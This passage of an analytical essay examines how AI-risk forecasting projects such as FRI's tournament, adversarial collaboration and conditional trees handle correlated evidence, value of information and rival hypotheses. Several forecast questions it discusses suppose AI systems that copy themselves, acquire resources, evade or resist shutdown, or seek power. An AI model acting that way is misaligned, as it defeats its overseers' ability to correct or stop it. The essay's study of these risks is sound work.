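The two events in section one each had a 20% chance of happening, and an 8% chance of happening together because both depended on fast AI progress. A forecaster who understands this link and one who thinks the events are independent will both enter 20% for each event, so they will get the same scores whatever happens, even though the second puts the chance of both at 4%.

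The forecaster who understands the link can still benefit indirectly. If one event happens, they will raise their forecast for the other from 20% to 40% and should score better from then on. But this requires one question to resolve well before the other, which may not happen if both close in 2040.

Linked questions can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Someone who guesses correctly that AI progress will be fast may do well on ten questions that all depend on it. If success on those questions has a correlation of 0.5, the ten results count as only about 1.8 independent tests under the effective-number formula.

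### Ways to reward an understanding of the links

Organisers could ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of the second event if the first happens. They could also ask for a joint forecast, which gives the probabilities that both events happen, only the first happens, only the second happens and neither happens. The Brier score works for four outcomes as well as two. The economist Robin Hanson applied the same principle to prediction markets, designing them so that people can bet on combinations of events or on one event given another.

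For the two events above, we can calculate how many similar but unrelated pairs the organisers would need before the forecasters' expected difference in score was twice its standard error:

| Question | Answer from the forecaster who understands the link | Answer from the other forecaster | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will both happen? | 8% | 4% | About 740 |
| If the first happens, will the second? | 40% | 20% | About 480, of which 96 would count |
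| Which of the four outcomes will happen? | 8%, 12%, 12%, 68% | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | About 460 |

All three methods give the better forecaster a better score on average, but the difference takes many questions to show. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had 100 to 150 questions a year, and even a tournament of that size could not reliably identify who understood links like this one. It would be easier to identify who understood stronger links.

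Another drawback of conditional questions is that organisers must cancel them if the condition isn't met. People may also misread the answers as predictions of what a policy would cause. For example, a catastrophe could be more likely given strict AI regulation simply because governments regulate after frightening accidents. Joint forecasts avoid cancelled questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question added. Matveyenko says many forecasters at RAND struggled with questions that had several options, especially those with five.

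Organisers can instead group related questions into clusters. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus combine this idea with scenario planning. They start with several scenarios, break each into causes and observable signs, and turn the signs into forecasting questions. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change. One of their examples is the question of how the AI landscape will change now that agents are available as desktop products.

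A map of such questions shows forecasters which answers have a common cause, so they know which forecasts should change together. Someone still has to estimate how strong the links are. If the questions aren't grouped into a cluster, forecasters may not look for links. Matveyenko remembers that each question felt independent, which he found interesting even though he couldn't save time by reusing what he had learned.

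### Can intelligence agencies combine the two approaches?

David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in 2018 that structured analytic techniques had spread because influential people endorsed them, not because tests had shown they worked. When people in an online discussion suggested testing ACH, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to support its main claims, and he doubted that a good test was feasible.

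Mandel and Tetlock also criticise the theory behind the techniques. Intelligence training constantly warns about overconfidence, but analysts can be underconfident too, and the warnings may only push them towards underconfidence. The techniques also leave many choices to the analyst. In ACH, one person may take "consistent" to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, while another takes it to mean that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to track the accuracy of their judgments, average them and, where past results justify it, make them more extreme.

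Tetlock helped to lead the Good Judgment Project and Mandel co-wrote several of the ACH trials, so their article is not independent confirmation of that research. Their case for testing is still strong, but their remedies would need a check on sources. Before the Iraq war, many analysts believed Iraq had mobile weapons plants because of claims from a source known as Curveball. If they had put the probability at 80% on average, extremizing with an exponent of 2 would have raised it to 94%. Scoring the forecasts would have revealed the error only after the invasion.

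In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that forecasting should complement structured techniques, not replace them. Analysts would keep methods such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an opponent's point of view, and add well-defined questions and numerical probabilities.

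An analyst could trace the main reports to their origins, and forecasters could then give probabilities knowing which reports overlap. This combination makes sense because tracing identifies shared information and forecasts can be scored later. But adding probabilities to a technique does not make it sound, so agencies would need to compare the scores of forecasters who use the combination with those of others who only forecast. Agencies may also find the combination hard to adopt. According to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022), US agencies have struggled to make crowd forecasts a regular part of their analysis.

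### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments, and organisers can easily ask many of them the same question. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that already had answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that shared bias.

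Spiro contrasts this correlation of 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is fair only if the human studies measured error as Spiro does, by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. By this measure, two perfect forecasters who both say 50% before every coin toss would make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, because neither can know how the coin will land. Some of the models' correlation must therefore come from unpredictable outcomes rather than a flaw they share.

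Newer models may be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites 2025 research that found errors are more correlated among more capable language models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test how best to divide five forecasts among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

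Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out lowered the best available combination's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking may be partly due to luck. They also measured similarity between forecasts rather than between errors, and accurate forecasts should be somewhat similar anyway.

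Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions and tested the weights on 94 others that closed after every model's training data ended. The weighted combinations were more accurate than any single model or simple average, which Douven attributes to the diversity of the models' answers.

The large commercial models had a 35.8% advantage over smaller ones on the full set of questions, but only an 8.9% advantage on the newer questions. Some models' training data probably included the outcomes of older questions. If several models learned an outcome from the same news story, their agreement reflects that shared source rather than forecasting skill.

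People who consult these models could bring the same errors into human tournaments. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear influence after accounting for their shared movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it does not rule out some influence.

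Researchers can use AI forecasters to study reasoning that is hard to observe in people. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,417 questions and a fixed archive of 15 million documents, and recorded their reasoning. The most accurate forecaster differed from the others mainly in considering rare, drastic events and in using pre-mortems (imagining that a forecast has failed and asking why). Both habits resemble structured analytic techniques. Researchers could use a similar archive to test source checking, by adding several rewritten copies of one report and measuring how far each copy moves the forecast.

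## Have AI risk tournaments used these methods?

AI risk tournaments have used these methods in part. Organisers have asked forecasters how one event would change their estimate of another, and have had people with opposing views explain their reasoning to each other. But as far as the published methods show, no project described here had forecasters trace their evidence to its origin systematically or compare it with rival hypotheses in a matrix. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is a researcher, ran most of these projects. Many people took part in several of them, so the projects' findings are also correlated evidence.

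### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI asked 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, to estimate the chances of various disasters. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's reasoning. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

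Each team wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments, and FRI offered prizes for good ones. These rationales are useful records of how people reasoned, but Hadshar's summary sorts the arguments by topic rather than by origin. It lists impressive recent progress and faster progress than predicted as separate reasons to expect advanced AI in time to matter, and sudden recent progress as a reason to think that advanced AI will emerge suddenly. All three may refer to the same few AI models, so a reader who tallies the arguments for early arrival may count one observation twice.

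Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 FRI rewarded people who best predicted what the other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Among both superforecasters and AI experts, people who scored well tended to give lower risks. The median extinction estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These lower estimates deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future.

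But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They were about as good as the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Someone who has heard a colleague's arguments can predict the colleague's answer without knowing more about AI, so a high score may partly measure how much information the group shares.

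The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI. FRI added some in a later survey and asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% on this assumption, compared with 0.225% in the tournament. Among AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

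The wording of the questions makes this conclusion less secure. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question was about human extinction and named no cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was also 1%. Some survey respondents probably considered only AI, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from assuming AGI and how much from counting nuclear war and pandemics.

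### Were the missed benchmarks one error or several?

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that superforecasters had predicted an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to a secondary account, the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

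How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on whether they made several mistakes or one. In an invented example, a forecaster gives each of four benchmark results a 10% chance, and all four occur. If the forecaster considered the results independent, they gave this outcome a probability of one in 10,000. But suppose they thought that fast progress was 12.5% likely, and that each result had an independent 80% chance under fast progress and no chance otherwise. Each result still has a 10% chance, but the probability of all four is 12.5% × 0.8⁴, or about 5%. The forecaster was then wrong only about whether progress would be fast, which they had considered unlikely but quite possible.

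The forecasters more likely made one main error about the pace of AI progress than a separate error on each benchmark. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected progress to come later than it did, and the same AI models tend to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. FRI could test this explanation by checking whether the individual forecasters who were least accurate on mathematics were also least accurate on the other benchmarks. The teams' rationales might help too. Some teams argued that scaling up existing methods would stop working and that progress would need new breakthroughs, and if those teams were wrong on every benchmark, they probably made a single mistake.

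A single mistake about the pace of AI progress would reflect less badly on the forecasters than four unrelated errors, but it may do more damage to their other forecasts because it affects every one that assumed the same pace. Unrelated errors would have little bearing on an estimate of extinction risk. The expected pace of progress matters more to that estimate, since many people who thought extinction unlikely did so partly because they expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2100.

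### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity and 11 who thought the danger serious. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all from the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

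| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. In a final survey, each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did.

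Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Counting all six as separate moves towards the sceptics would count that one development three times.

The groups' information overlapped in other ways. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and suggested reading on AI risk for the sceptics. Sceptics could also question experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. This was a sensible way to make sure the sceptics heard a strong case, but the 11 sceptics did not examine the evidence for AI risk independently, because they shared a reading list.

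Rosenberg and colleagues compared rival hypotheses about why the groups disagreed, but not about AI itself. They considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events later, or saw the world differently. They found moderate evidence against the first explanation and concluded that different expectations about near-term events explained little of the gap. The groups were closer in the longer term. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The comparison resembles ACH, but the four explanations can all be partly true, and the researchers didn't score the evidence against each one.

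### Which indicators would change people's minds?

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and it selected four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. These were among the most informative, with the median answers from the group concerned:

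| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | Sceptical | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
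| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |

The figures in a row may come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other. In the second row, for example, both risks are higher than the sceptics' overall median.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something new. That is reasonable, but a colleague's opinion may be based on evidence with the same origin as the forecaster's own. Suppose testers find that an AI model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and superforecasters raise their estimates in response. A sceptic who updates on both the test and the superforecasters' reaction has counted the test twice.

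The concerned group's list contains a clearer case of repetition. Two of its five most informative questions were almost the same. Both were about whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The group's median probability was 40% in the ten-minute forecast and 25% in the hour-long one, which also gives some idea of how unstable quick forecasts are.

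This METR question was the best one for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of forecasters, one from each group, learning the answer would reduce the gap between the two estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. FRI did not ask for forecasts conditional on several answers at once, so its data don't show how much of the disagreement many such questions would explain together. Ten questions that each explain 5% of the gap might together explain half of it or little more than 5%.

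### How value of information works

FRI ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from an answer. Forecasters give the probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability that the indicator event C happens, and the probability of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe if C doesn't happen follows from those three. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain the calculation, which first measures the distance *D* between the original probability *p* and a revised one, *q*:

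***D* = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))**

VOI is the average of this distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

**VOI = P(C) × *D* if C happens + P(not C) × *D* if C doesn't happen**

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate rises to 28% if it does and falls to 15.7% if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, the two distances are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the VOI is 0.0045.

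That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the maximum VOI Alice could get, which is the VOI of learning for certain whether there will be a catastrophe. For someone at 20%, the maximum is 0.217, so the question provides about 2.1% of it. On this measure, the median was 1.15% for the sceptics' best question and 2.43% for the concerned group's. Those figures are for the question that was best for each group as a whole, but individuals found different questions useful. When FRI used each person's own best question instead, the medians were 9.5% for sceptics and 5.3% for the concerned group.

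### Informative questions and diagnostic evidence

VOI takes into account both the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence and the chance of seeing it. Alice's likelihood ratio is 1.56, because her odds of catastrophe would rise by that factor if she learned that AI has shown this ability. The sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The likelihood ratio is about 13, so this would be highly diagnostic evidence for them, but they gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening, and its VOI was low. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags", which is wise, because an organisation that monitored only questions with high VOI could fail to prepare for the strongest warnings.

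The comparison with ACH reveals a larger difference. VOI in these projects concerns a single yes-or-no question, so it treats every future without a catastrophe as the same. Both groups' median VOI was zero for the question of whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. One participant explained that strong growth could be a good sign, because it might mean AI was well enough aligned to be useful, or a bad one, because it would mean AI was more capable. An invented example shows what happens when those two effects cancel out:

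| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of strong growth | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances slowly | 50% | 0.1 | 20% |
| AI advances fast and people keep control of it | 30% | 0.5 | 60% |
| AI advances fast and causes a catastrophe | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

The risk of catastrophe stays at 20% whether or not growth is strong, so the VOI is zero. But strong growth is still very diagnostic, because it raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%. An analyst who ranked questions by VOI alone would discard this evidence, while one who compared all three hypotheses would keep it and look next for signs of whether people can control fast-moving AI.

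VOI also depends on how a forecaster imagines the event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI system that resists being shut down. A worried participant may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic pictures a harmless incident that technically meets the question's wording. Asking what else could produce the same observation, as ACH requires, would reveal that difference before anyone gave a number.

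### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each branch shows how the probability of the final outcome changes when an event does or doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether building such trees with experts would lead to better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events at successive dates that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate, and said what the new estimate would be after each event. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Its staff turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. FRI chose a smaller set using their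 answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set.

FRI compared 13 of its questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the average VOI of FRI's questions was nine times that of the platform questions (*p* = .025, meaning that a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the two groups were equal). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10).

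The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. Platforms don't try to maximise VOI, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' quick ratings, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The nine-fold difference therefore reflects both the interviews and the filter. The researchers had collected 265 platform questions, so they could have filtered those the same way and compared the best of each.

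Individual forecasters also had a large influence on the results. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Its VOI averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster's answers gave 25%. That person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but that it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person's answers, the average VOI falls to about 0.5% of the maximum.

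### Did anyone measure how the indicators depend on one another?

McCaslin and colleagues used joint hypotheses for four of 75 indicators. They asked the superforecasters about the event just described and three others: experts judging extinction-level pathogens to be feasible, AI causing over a million deaths without an effective response, and developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI system. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations, each of which is a joint hypothesis like those for two questions in section six. Seven people gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred.

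The answers show why the separate results can't simply be multiplied. Considered separately, the four events raised the superforecasters' estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. The product is more than 1,400, which would raise their starting estimate of 0.25% to over 100%. When the superforecasters considered all four events happening together, their estimate rose by a factor of only 10.7. The comparison isn't exact, because one person's extreme answer affects the separate averages more than the combined figure, and because the group's starting estimate had risen to 0.94% by then.

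It is harder to say how much the events themselves depend on each other. In the earlier survey, the superforecasters gave the pathogen question an average probability of 39% and the AI deaths question 6%. If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be 2.3%. In the combined survey the figure was 2.8%, which suggests a weak positive link. With so few people, and several months between the surveys, the difference could easily be noise.

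Thinking about combinations may have changed some people's views. Between the surveys, two of the seven raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either recent events or the exercise itself could be responsible. Because the exercise was so laborious, FRI did not ask the concerned experts to do it. Nobody therefore knows whether the two groups see different links between the same events, which might partly explain their disagreement.

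### The same people in three studies

McCaslin and colleagues observe that in both their project and the adversarial collaboration, less worried participants preferred questions about concrete harm from AI, while more worried ones preferred questions about its capabilities and alignment. This looks like a finding that a second study has repeated, but the two studies drew on the same people:

| Study | Less worried participants | More worried participants |
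|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters who answered on AI | About 30 AI experts |
| Adversarial collaboration | 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament | 11 people whom Open Philanthropy staff and others had suggested |
| Conditional trees survey | 8 superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration | 11 experts from the collaboration's list of candidates |

The second study is good evidence that these superforecasters have stable preferences. It is much weaker evidence about superforecasters in general, particularly since the group had debated AI risk together for two months before answering. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a journal article on the same adversarial collaboration as the earlier report, so the two count as one study.

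The experts FRI interviewed for the conditional trees were not an independent sample either. The researchers started with recommendations from their funders and their own contacts, then found others through them. Of the 21 experts, 15 named an indicator related to alignment. People who recommend one another may well have learned from one another, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 15 opinions from separate fields would be. McCaslin and colleagues say their sample wasn't meant to be representative.

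### The expert panel, Metaculus and scenario maps

Since 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80% that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date for that agreement, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050. A person who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at about 40%.

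This clearly links two questions, but the members are predicting their own future opinion. If they come to agree because they all read the same influential article, the question will resolve just as it would if each had examined the evidence alone. However, if the survey is repeated and many members change their answers after one AI release, the organisers can ask them whether that release was the reason.

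Metaculus has many questions that assume AGI. McCaslin and colleagues list two that were among its top five in July 2024, both about the world five years after AGI. One was whether an AI company would be a military power, and the other was how many digital people (minds that run as software) there would be if any existed. Forecasters answer the two questions separately, so the results don't show whether the two outcomes are likely to occur together. Metaculus also offers conditional pairs, in which people forecast one event assuming that another happens, and again assuming that it doesn't. These two forecasts and a probability for the other event are enough to calculate the probabilities of all four combinations of the two events.

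Integrated Strategic Forecasting, the scenario method from section seven, is the closest of these projects to intelligence tradecraft. It cites the handbook of structured analytic techniques by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. The team also uses VOI, borrowed from FRI, to decide which signs are worth turning into forecasting questions. They reconsider their scenarios when a question resolves in a surprising way or contradicts a key assumption, which serves a similar purpose to Heuer's last step in ACH.

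However, scenarios are not quite rival hypotheses, because two of them can share most of their features and a sign may fit both equally well. To find out which scenario was gaining support, planners would have to judge how likely each sign was under every scenario, as analysts do row by row in an ACH matrix. An AI tool helped produce the method's map of questions about desktop agents. The map shows how questions can be grouped, but only scored forecasts could establish whether people who use such a map predict better than people who don't.

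### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, object to the whole practice of putting probabilities on AI existential risk. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can't count past cases, as insurers do, because no past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe. Forecasters also can't calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as scientists sometimes do, because there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of a rare and unprecedented event.

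Arithmetic supports their last point. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, another gives 0.1%, and none of the events happens. That result is only about 2.5 times as likely if the second forecaster is right as if the first is. After 300 such events, it would be about 15 times as likely. AI forecasters will not get 300 unrelated tests, because most of their questions depend on the same few trends.

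FRI's researchers concede much of this. McCaslin and colleagues write that there is little evidence that long-range forecasts are accurate, and that nobody knows how well people make conditional forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention research by Tetlock in which experts' 25-year forecasts were better than simple extrapolation from base rates, but only on some types of question, and were much less accurate than two-year forecasts.

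The forecasters' best reply is that policymakers may not need an exact figure. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the risk from AI, but when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among several dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but the estimates don't justify a decision that would be the same at 1% and 25%.

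Forecasters can also say that their near-term questions will be scored and can help governments decide what to watch for. This is more persuasive, because a government can monitor tests for dangerous capabilities without believing anyone's forecast for 2100. But the rankings are still uncertain, since McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in VOI between any two questions in their main survey. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody should treat 0.12% or 20% as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation. Their objection is weaker against using conditional forecasts to find out which evidence people on both sides would accept.

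### A verdict on the three practices

| Project | Tracing sources | Comparing rival hypotheses | Linking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Teams wrote down arguments, but did not group them by origin | Teams recorded arguments for and against | A later survey asked about extinction given AGI |
| Adversarial collaboration | Some participants explained why they had changed their estimates | Two opposed groups summarised and challenged each other's views | Participants linked each indicator to catastrophe separately |
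| Conditional trees | Interviewers asked some experts what had influenced them | Not part of the method | Seven people assessed 16 combinations of four indicators |
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting | No separate step | Planners develop several scenarios | A map groups related questions |

**Tracing sources** is the least developed practice. The interviewers' question about influences came closest, but it was one of several optional questions at the end of a busy hour, and it did not affect how FRI weighted anyone's answers. Individual forecasters may be much more careful than this suggests. A superforecaster who reads three articles about a new AI model may well notice that all three rely on the developer's announcement and adjust for it without recording it. Organisers could check by asking forecasters to name the source behind each large change in their estimates.

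Participants often **compared rival hypotheses**, but informally. They had to understand views they rejected, which many users of ACH never have to do. They did not have to say how probable each piece of evidence would be if the other side were right. Some probably considered this privately, and the sceptics who said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would change their minds were reasoning in a similar way.

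**Linking questions** is the best documented method, because the links are themselves forecasts. Nearly all of these links connect one indicator to one final outcome. The main evidence on links among the indicators is the survey of seven superforecasters, all from one side of the debate. Other forecasters must also have such links in mind, since anyone who expects fast AI progress will adjust several answers together. But unless they record the links, nobody else can check them, and organisers can't account for them when combining the forecasts.
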